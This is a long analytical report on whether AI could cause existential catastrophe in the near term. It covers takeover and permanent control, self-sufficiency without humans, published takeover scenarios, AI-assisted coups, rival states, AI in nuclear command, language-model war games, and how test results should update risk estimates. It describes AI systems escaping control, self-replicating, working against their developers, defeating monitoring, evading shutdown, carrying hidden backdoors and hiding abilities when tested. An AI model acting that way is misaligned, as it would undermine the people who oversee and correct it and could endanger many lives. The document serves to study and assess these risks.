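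This reply is weaker if the AI is a superintelligence, which might make a weapon and get it to everyone in ways that people cannot foresee. For a human-level system, the possibility of a method nobody has described is a good reason not to put the risk of extinction at zero. But showing that extinction is feasible requires explaining roughly how the weapon would be made and how it would reach everyone.

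## Taking control and keeping it

An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to reach people on remote islands, but one that wanted to rule could leave them alone as long as they posed no threat. The Existential Risk Observatory based its reply to RAND on this point. People who seize a country seldom kill everyone in it, and the Observatory cites the Netherlands in 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam on 14 May, the Dutch army surrendered, and Germany occupied a country of about 9 million people. That is one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. At the same rate, an attacker could subdue the whole world by killing about a million people.

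The calculation leaves out the German army, which had been advancing through the Netherlands for four days. The Dutch were already losing when the raid, and a German threat to bomb Utrecht next, persuaded them to surrender. In Britain, German bombing killed more than 40,000 civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, or about one person in 1,200. That was over six times the Dutch share, but Britain had no German army on its soil and kept fighting.

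The Observatory is right that a conqueror only has to convince people that resistance is hopeless, but an AI would need something in place of an army to do that. Karnofsky suggests in Cold Takes that the systems might already operate a country's drones, make a deal with a government, or become destructive enough that people would hesitate to attack their headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Destructive power could protect a base, but it would not give the systems control of anyone outside it, just as North Korea's weapons deter invasion without letting it govern its neighbours.

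The occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, when Allied armies defeated Germany. If an AI ruled every major country, no outside army could intervene. Human regimes also often fall because a leader dies or the guards change sides. An AI would not grow old, and it could use many copies of itself to watch for resistance, so it might avoid both problems if its copies stayed loyal to one another.

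Even so, a regime that lasts a long time may still fall eventually. A regime with a constant 1 per cent chance of falling each year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. Control can be permanent only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the regime would have about a 90 per cent chance of never falling. A new AI ruler might be quite easy to overthrow at first and still stay in power permanently, provided it became steadily harder to remove. That would depend largely on whether it continued to need people.

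### How long the machines would last without people

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sets a demanding test for self-sufficiency. AI systems pass if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make those into chips. The test covers what people have built as well as what the systems could do in principle, so an AI that knew how to run a power station would still fail if nobody had given it the robots to do so.

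Today's AI systems are nowhere near able to survive without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, though she would like someone to count them properly. If an AI killed the people it depends on, it would fail too. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that this prospect would deter a system with long-term goals, but not one that didn't care about its own survival.

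Electricity would fail first. Data centres typically keep enough diesel for a few days at most, and the public grid would not run for long without people to supply fuel and repair faults. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could continue until something broke that had to be repaired by hand.

The chips would last longer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month at IBM, where many faults needed repair by the vendor. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses data from the Titan supercomputer, whose graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. AI Impacts gives a lifetime of five to seven years. If failures continued at a constant rate and nobody repaired anything, the share of hardware still working would be:

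| Assumption | After 1 year | After 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% fails each month | 54% | 5% | 1.1 years |
| Average life of 2.8 years | 70% | 17% | 1.9 years |
| 2% fails each month | 78% | 30% | 2.9 years |
| Average life of 6 years | 85% | 43% | 4.2 years |

These figures are rough. A restart clears some faults, which makes the table too pessimistic, but one dead chip can make a whole group of linked chips less useful, as *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) explains. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) projects that even where staff replace broken parts, large systems would need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity to cover failures.

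But a surviving AI would not need most of the world's chips. Suppose it had 10 million and needed only 16 to run one large model. If 5 per cent of the remaining chips were lost each month, the number still working would fall below 16 after about 22 years. Spare chips could therefore keep a small AI population running for a long time, but only if something could find, move, connect and power them.

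### What robots can do

Robots would have to do that job, and those of 2026 are not capable enough. Cotra told Lee that manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but agreed that the robots were not very useful yet. She thinks their main weakness is their brains. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more capable.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far behind humans'. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up fragile objects without crushing them. People can also work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee thinks it will usually be cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Factories could then be highly automated and still stop working if the people left.

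The number of robots is also a problem. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double production every year. They would have made about 630,000 by the end of 2031 and would not pass 10 million until 2035. To pass 10 million by the end of 2031, they would have to roughly quadruple production every year. Even then, 10 million robots would replace 10 million workers only if each could do one worker's job and none had worn out.

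Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree partly about superintelligence. Cotra thinks it might bypass ordinary robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Without such an invention, self-sufficiency by 2031 looks unlikely given the robot numbers.

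An AI might also lack the skills to replace human workers. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. AI Impacts argues that an AI would therefore have to practise these jobs before it could safely do without people, and that people would notice. But they might approve, because chip companies have good commercial reasons to automate their factories. Cotra expects them to race to do so once AI is capable enough. An AI could then learn to run its own supply chain through work its customers were paying for.

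### Keeping people at work

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay firmly in control while still relying on people, rather than robots, for essential physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can direct them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, though he doubts people would put up with it.

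The German occupation of the Netherlands suggests that many would. Most Dutch civil servants stayed in their jobs, and the Germans governed largely through them. The occupiers deported and murdered more than 100,000 Jews, about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population, with the help of Dutch records and police. This supports the Observatory's claim that a ruler already in control can kill on a large scale much more easily than an outside attacker can.

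In September 1944, Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupation at the request of their government in exile. The Germans withstood the strike by bringing in their own crews to keep military trains moving. They also blocked food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks, and about 20,000 people died in the famine that winter. An AI without robots could replace strikers only with other people, who might also refuse.

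The number of people an AI ruler needs is therefore crucial. If one person in a thousand served it willingly, it would have about 8 million helpers worldwide. That would be too few if it needed tens of millions of workers, but plenty if automation had reduced the number to a few thousand. The helpers would also have to be in the right places. Lee points out that if the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody at that mine would have to be ready to do the work.

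An AI ruler could use human workers to build the robots that would replace them. Each new robot would reduce the remaining workers' power to resist, so the risk of overthrow would fall every year, as it must for control to be permanent. People would have their best chance of regaining control early on, while a strike could still shut off the electricity.

### Two published scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed story of an AI takeover, follows this order. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its research. By September 2027, it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system better than any human at AI research. Tests suggest Agent-4 is working against the company, but a committee of company and government representatives still votes 6–4 to keep using it because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

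Agent-4 then designs a superintelligent successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to politicians and generals, and by the end of 2028 it directs factories that make a million robots a month. It later merges with its Chinese counterpart, and the combined system kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In another ending, people slow down and keep control.

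People lose any plausible chance of regaining control two and a half years before the killing starts. By the time it does, the AI has its own industry, so it does not depend on human workers, and it has drones to hunt down survivors. The two difficulties RAND emphasised, isolated communities and failing infrastructure, therefore hardly matter.

The scenario gets around them by assuming a superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecasts are much better grounded up to the end of 2026, where they mostly extend existing trends. From October 2027 they are guessing at the strategy of systems that surpass the best humans in most domains. They point out that the successor wins influence through ordinary lobbying, and that this would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. But the scenario also requires the successor to design the robots,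 run the economy and defeat the monitoring, which a typical lobbyist could not do.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative scenario by another writer, describes AI systems that stay closer to human level for longer. In mid-2026 a developer publishes an open-weight model that can copy itself across rented computers. By November about 100,000 copies are operating outside anyone's control, and by April 2027 about a million are. Most just earn money. About 3 per cent pursue destructive goals, but these copies are only about as good at hacking as human professionals, so most of their attacks on infrastructure fail. They also lack the computing power to improve themselves much.

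No published evidence suggests that close to 100,000 such copies existed by November 2026, so the scenario predicted them too early. It is still a useful comparison because, like Karnofsky's argument, it involves a huge number of AIs with roughly human ability. The table shows what each scenario relies on at each of the six steps.

| Step | *AI 2027* | *Rogue Replication Timeline* |
|---|---|---|
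| Capability | Extrapolation at first, then superintelligence | Extrapolation, with some support from replication tests |
| Catastrophic course | Experimental evidence of misalignment, but speculation about the final goal | Human orders, which need little further explanation |
| Resources | A company supplies the chips; a superintelligence builds the robot industry | Extrapolation from agents' ability to earn money and hack |
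| Avoiding shutdown | People decide to continue; a superintelligence then defeats the monitoring | Extrapolation: there are too many copies to remove cheaply |
| Decisive harm or power | Superintelligence | The human-level copies never achieve it |
| Permanence | Superintelligence with its own robots | The human-level copies never achieve it |

The human-level copies cause crime, disruption and political alarm but do not take over. The greater threat comes later, from Agent-4. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, a comparison of several such stories, likewise treats the earliest replicating agents as too limited to matter much. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* ends with two politically balanced blocs that share power under the supervision of a superintelligence bound by treaty.

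Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a third story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, thinks as a single mind across 200,000 chips and completes more than a trillion steps of thought in sixteen hours. A person would need about 14,000 years to think that many words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video version made Sable more like current models, which run as separate copies and reason in words. The video's makers argue that a takeover might therefore require no major breakthrough in design. That is reasonable, but their Sable still has to be far more capable than current models.

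These stories show where writers who take the danger seriously found they needed a superintelligence, but they aren't evidence that the events will happen. In *AI 2027*, the superintelligence takes over after people decide to ignore the warning signs. That decision is one of the more believable parts of the story, since OpenAI's staff also let a suspicious test continue in June 2026.

### Coups with AI help

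A person who already holds power could carry out several of the steps that these scenarios leave to a superintelligence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company might use AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom might refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this safeguard.

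The safeguard worked in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, as obedient machines would not have been. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law, and Yoon withdrew the order about six hours after announcing it.

Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers. Leaders might replace staff with AI loyal to them personally. Someone might secretly train a system to serve one person while it appears to serve everybody. Or a small group might have sole access to AI exceptionally good at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Some evidence suggests that a secret loyalty could go undetected. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 but to insert flaws when told it was 2024. This behaviour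 survived standard safety training.

A hidden habit in a coding test is much simpler than loyalty to a plotter throughout a long coup. But a coup requires less of an AI than taking over on its own would, because the plotter already has an office, a budget and legal authority. The system only has to do the work that people would refuse to do. By 2031 AI could probably handle much of the surveillance and administration. Whether it could replace enough soldiers depends on how fast armies automate, and they tend to be slow to trust new systems with lethal force.

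Seizing one country would not be an existential catastrophe. Other countries would survive, and dictators eventually die, often leaving successors to fight over what they built. For the outcome to be permanent, the regime would have to dominate the world and outlast its founder. An AI with no ambitions of its own might help it do so by enforcing the founder's rules long after the founder's death. Automation would then stop the population from bringing the regime down through strikes or mutinies. If the AI did have aims of its own, the dictator might have removed every human check that could have stopped it from taking over.

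### Handing power over gradually

People could also lose control without any AI plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, businesses and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. These effects could reinforce one another. For example, owners of automated companies could use their wealth to influence politics and obtain laws that favoured further automation.

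Oil-rich states are a partial precedent. Some governments funded by oil need little tax from their citizens and give them little say in return. But Norway also grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil. A government's economic dependence on its citizens is therefore only one of the things that keep it responsive. People who still had votes, property and independent courts could use them to share the gains from AI or reverse course.

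How far gradual disempowerment goes depends largely on how fast AI takes over human work. If AI took over 5 per cent of the remaining human work each year, people would still be doing 77 per cent of their current work after five years. At 20 per cent a year, they would be doing 33 per cent. Even that third could give them considerable power if it included running power stations and repairing machines, and the limits of current robots suggest that it would. Gradual disempowerment could therefore be well under way by 2031, but it is unlikely to be complete.

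AI control would become permanent if people could no longer reverse it and survive. If AI systems ran the farms, the electricity supply and the police, and nobody still knew how to do those jobs, switching the systems off could cause a famine. A vote to switch them off might also have no effect if the police followed the systems' orders. Society could prevent this by keeping enough trained people and manual controls to run essential services without AI, but that would be expensive and would look wasteful as long as the AI worked well.

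## Whether rival states make catastrophe harder or easier

Competition between states could weaken the defences against AI, because a government may be unwilling to pay for spare staff and manual controls if a rival saves the money and gets ahead. But competition also means that a system trying to take over the world would have to get past several governments that distrust one another, each with its own army, spies and AI systems.

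### The balance-of-power objection

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they watch one another closely. If an AI secretly built a robot factory or a huge data centre in one country, a foreign intelligence agency might notice before the host government did. Even after taking over that country, the AI would still face the others. If it needed to control all nine and had an independent 80 per cent chance with each, its chance of succeeding everywhere would be about 13 per cent. The attempts might not be independent, however, because governments buy much of the same software and a single flaw could expose several of them.

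Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state close to dominating the world through AI would provoke rivals to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. They call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". It might stop a dangerous project, but only if rivals knew how far the project had got. Bombing a data centre could also start a war.

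In Cold Takes, Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about AI. He thinks that answer fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together. The conflict would then be between AI systems and people rather than between countries, and the outcome would depend on each side's numbers and resources. A country that relied on AI to fly its drones and defend its networks would lose both in that conflict.

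*Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this answer assumes the same coordination among AI systems as the rest of Karnofsky's argument. Such coordination would be especially hard for systems working for rival states. They would have to find one another, agree on how to divide what they won, and trust each other to keep the bargain. Any of them could reveal the plan to its own government and earn more trust by doing so.

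Similar training might make it easier for AI systems to reach an agreement with each other, since developers use much the same methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs. But two systems can have similar goals without either gaining from the other's success, as when each has the goal of getting high marks from its own grader.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate on a large scale, but they all ran on one company's computers and faced the same test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two hostile nuclear powers, including games between two copies of the same model. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and one side had won by turn 7. Two copies of Gemini 3 Flash reached nuclear use on the first turn. Being the same model did not stop the copies from fighting, but Payne had told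 them to play enemies and gave them no opportunity to join forces against people, so the games are little evidence of what they would do if they had one.

Karnofsky's coalition is therefore possible, but there is almost no direct evidence for it. Without such a coalition, rival states remain a serious obstacle to one system permanently controlling the world, but much less of an obstacle to a disaster that needs no one's cooperation, such as a pandemic or a war.

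### Haste, secrecy and military access

A developer with a year's lead can spend three months on safety tests and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead cannot. In *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing its lead. Both sides in a race may reason this way, and each may then run a system it does not trust to keep a rival it trusts even less from getting ahead.

Rivalry also discourages governments from admitting that something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent about a day investigating the same agents without realizing it, although neither had much reason to hide the facts from the other. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from American servers and might well have taken it for an American attack. To explain the accident, the American government would have had to reveal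 a failure at a leading laboratory and then persuade China that the explanation was true.

A direct line between the two governments would help with this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September 2026 to set one up. It will be useful only if officials are willing to share embarrassing facts before they fully understand them.

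Competition also gives armies a reason to adopt AI, which could give an AI system equipment it would otherwise have to steal. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubted that autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets, would soon be able to do this, because of the number an attacker would have to make and their cost. They also expected most early military uses to be in areas like logistics and maintenance. They saw much more danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons, which can already kill on that scale.

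### Raising the risk without being the direct cause

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe that people bring about. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make this argument without assuming AI more capable than the systems of the time or their near successors. They use Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, which is something that may not be an existential risk in itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's response to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

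Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe how AI could act as a risk factor. Social media algorithms that spread falsehoods could make people less willing to accept quarantine or vaccines during a pandemic. Political polarisation could stop legislatures from dealing with any large danger, and an arms race could draw money and attention away from all such dangers. They tentatively identify relations between states as the most important area for research, because tension between them affects five of the six sources of existential risk they consider.

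One of their paths runs from ordinary competition to nuclear war:

1. One country makes rapid progress in AI, and a rival fears that it will fall behind economically and militarily.
2. The two begin an arms race. They cooperate less and spend more on military AI.
3. AI makes it easier to break into computer networks, so each side learns more about the other's forces and worries more about its own.
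4. A political crisis turns military. One side comes to believe that it would do better to strike first than to wait.
5. It launches nuclear weapons, the other side retaliates, and smoke from the fires causes famine far from the fighting.

This path doesn't require any AI system to disobey anyone. The first two steps already describe US-China relations fairly well. The third is less certain, because AI also helps defenders, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. The fourth is the least certain, since the United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without reaching it.

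The map shows which effects are possible but not how large they are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any comparison of the paths speculative, and they deliberately leave out most of the ways AI might reduce the same dangers. As a rough illustration, suppose nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and AI raises this to 1.2 per cent. Over five years, the chance of war rises from 4.9 to 5.9 per cent. If such a war had a 5 per cent chance of permanently ruining humanity's future, AI would have added about 1 in 2,000 to the risk of existential catastrophe. The added risk of nuclear war would be terrible in itself, but on these assumptions most such wars would not be existential catastrophes.

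If two governments destroyed humanity in a war they fought partly because they were competing over AI, it would be odd to say that an AI system had caused the catastrophe. But such competition means AI can make an existential catastrophe more likely even if no AI system could cause one, so refuting every takeover scenario would not show that AI is safe.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

Computers have long helped to warn of nuclear attack. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. More advanced AI could change how these systems process and check information and present it to commanders.

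In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches.

Better software might prevent some of these errors but make the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose a system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, while a real attack comes on one day in a million. Only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about one alarm in 100 would be real, so an officer should still doubt any single alarm. But that officer might serve for a whole career without seeing a false alarm, and would find it harder to doubt one if it came.

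Kimball (2026) similarly argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. AI could also leave them less time to think, or omit the best option from those it presents. Kimball therefore considers it necessary but not sufficient to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a weapon cannot attack unless a person selects or approves the target.

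All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have endorsed human control over nuclear use in some form, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Their wording differs. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a person involved in "informing and executing" a president's decisions on nuclear use, which seems to cover warning and analysis as well as the launch itself. The 2024 joint statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it would allow AI to prepare everything the leader sees. Russia has said that human judgement plays a decisive role, and India has said that decisions on nuclear use will stay under human control.

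These states have been less willing to accept rules set by others. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained. Britain, France and the United States objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI, while Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first.

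### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces already use language models, and the models' advice could reach the people who decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though nobody has announced that a model will make that decision. Two studies from 2026 tested what advice the models might give.

Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, including one game of each model against itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that player.

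Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated attacks or threats that GPT-5.2 had already chosen. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

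Testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have missed how often it used nuclear weapons under time pressure. It rarely used them when there was no deadline, and it lost all of those games that it played against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of its matches.

The other study found much more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about nuclear policy, including 76 crisis scenarios. In each scenario, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats and use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of answers, well below the 40 per cent that random choice would produce.

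Part of the difference may come from the number of decisions. The highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found was a 1.9 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision. At that rate, a model would have a 32 per cent chance of choosing it at least once in 20 independent decisions. Payne's models also faced an opponent that kept escalating, in a game that one side had to win. Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so it is unclear whether human leaders would have done better.

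The more worrying result from Jensen and colleagues is that the models were inconsistent. They asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. The models in both studies are now out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. A president who had time to ask such an inconsistent model only once could not tell whether it would give the opposite answer if asked again.

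These results fit an argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in the magazine Noema in 2023. They think if AI controlled nuclear weapons, a flawed and not very intelligent system would be more likely to cause a disaster than a superintelligent one. Their example is the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which simply sets off its bombs under conditions fixed in advance. They conclude that autonomous AI should have no place in the nuclear chain of command.

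Richards and colleagues are right that a flawed AI system involved in nuclear decisions is a closer danger than one with a hidden goal. The flawed system could help start a nuclear war simply by making an error at the wrong moment, without escaping human control or finding allies. But nuclear war would leave many survivors, and an unreliable warning system would have no plan for dealing with them and no ability to hunt them down or rule them. Richards and colleagues also expect people to notice and intervene if governments start building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. That is optimistic about programmes that states keep secret, particularly since the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned in September 2026 that safeguards were not keeping up with the use of AI in nuclear systems.

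### Promises and chips

In its account of the September 2026 summit, China said that it and the United States could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This agreement goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

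Rival governments that fear the same outcome have a reason to cooperate even if they barely trust each other. The British Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and that he would pursue this through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The same month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

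Companies have made commitments too. In September, American developers signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Each company can now be cautious with less risk of falling behind its main American competitors, because they have promised the same. Chinese developers did not sign, so the risk of falling behind them remains.

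Chips are easier for governments to control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs most of them, so a few governments can restrict the supply. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

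The rule could make a catastrophe less likely by giving American companies a longer lead, which they might use to work on safety, and by giving officials better records of where powerful chips are. It could also do harm. If one country dominates AI, there are fewer independent systems to resist a takeover that begins there, and China has more reason to fear being left behind. That fear is more dangerous because chip factories are concentrated in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

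Controls on chips are at least easier to verify than promises to keep humans in control. An inspector can count the chips in a building and measure the electricity the building uses, but can't tell from seeing an officer at a command post whether that officer would ever overrule the machine.

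## What evidence would raise or lower the estimate

Most evidence about AI catastrophe is harder to interpret than an inspector's count of the chips in a building, which anyone can check. Two people often draw opposite conclusions from the same test result or accident, so it helps to ask how much a single result should change the estimate.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

An observation supports the claim that a near-future catastrophe is feasible only if the observation is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

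odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if catastrophe is feasible ÷ its chance if not).

If someone initially puts the chance that catastrophe is feasible at 5 per cent, the odds are 1 to 19. Evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is feasible as if it is not raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent. The estimate should not change in response to evidence that is equally likely either way, even if that evidence is frightening.

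An escape that people contained, such as the Hugging Face incident, probably has a likelihood ratio only a little above 1. If catastrophe is feasible, we would expect agents to break out of a test at some point beforehand, but skilled hacking and careless monitoring would produce escapes even if it is not. If the chance of such an escape is 90 per cent when catastrophe is feasible and 60 per cent when it is not, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate rises from 5 to 7.3 per cent. If an easy shutdown is also only four-fifths as likely when catastrophe is feasible, the combined ratio falls to 1.2 and the estimate rises only to 5.9 per cent. An escape that resisted a determined search for months would be much stronger evidence. If its chances were 30 per cent and 2 per cent, it would raise the estimate from 5 to 44 per cent.

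Similar incidents should count for less than independent ones. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would raise an estimate of 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. Ten escapes through the same weak monitoring at the same few companies should raise it less, because they are closer to one observation than to ten.

These chances are guesses, but writing them down shows where people disagree. In 2023, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked 22 people to do this. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. One question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". If so, the median sceptic would raise the chance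 of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which implies a ratio of about ten.

Participants differed widely in how much they would raise their estimates. One worried participant would go from 22.9 to 30.5 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5, and one sceptic would go only from 0.20 to 0.22 per cent. Another sceptic pointed out that a model might barely have these abilities, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

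### Tests and incidents

A model may recognise that it is in a capability test and behave better, or perform worse, than it otherwise would, which makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a test detects a dangerous ability 80 per cent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If we thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a model had the ability, a clean result would reduce that to about 1 per cent. If dangerous models recognised the test half the time and hid the ability, a clean result would reduce it only to about 3 per cent.

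The other error is to leave out real-world obstacles, which makes an agent look more dangerous than it is. For example, researchers who plant an easy flaw in an undefended server learn whether an agent can exploit the flaw, but not how often it would find such a server or what the owner would do next. Nobody knows the size of either error, so we cannot assume that the two cancel out.

Testers can make their results more reliable by hiding tests among a model's ordinary work, training the model on the dangerous task so that it is harder for it to underperform, or hiring defenders who aren't told when the attack will come. Better tests cost more, and a developer testing its own product may settle for weaker ones. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Even with access to unpublished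 material, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. A company's reassurance should lower an estimate less when outsiders find the argument for it weak, though METR's finding does not show that the risk was high.

METR also assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs without human knowledge. This is partway to a yes on Rosenberg and colleagues' question, but starting a small operation inside a company is much easier than surviving outside one. In 2023 the median sceptic put the chance of a yes by 2030 at 1 per cent, so even partial progress by early 2026 should have surprised the sceptics.

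Incidents include all the frictions that tests leave out, but they are harder to count because companies discover only some of them and publish fewer. The number also grows with use, so companies that run ten times as many agents should expect about ten times as many incidents, even if each agent is as dangerous as before. To tell whether agents are becoming more dangerous, outsiders would need to know how many were running and under what safeguards. It is reassuring when a defence stops an agent as planned, but when an agent stops because its task is over, we learn little about whether anyone could have stopped it.

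### History and scenarios

In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both observations are true, but neither precedent closely resembles the present case. AI differs from earlier technologies because it could pursue plans of its own, and it differs from the humans who reached those continents because it depends on people, its potential rivals, for electricity.

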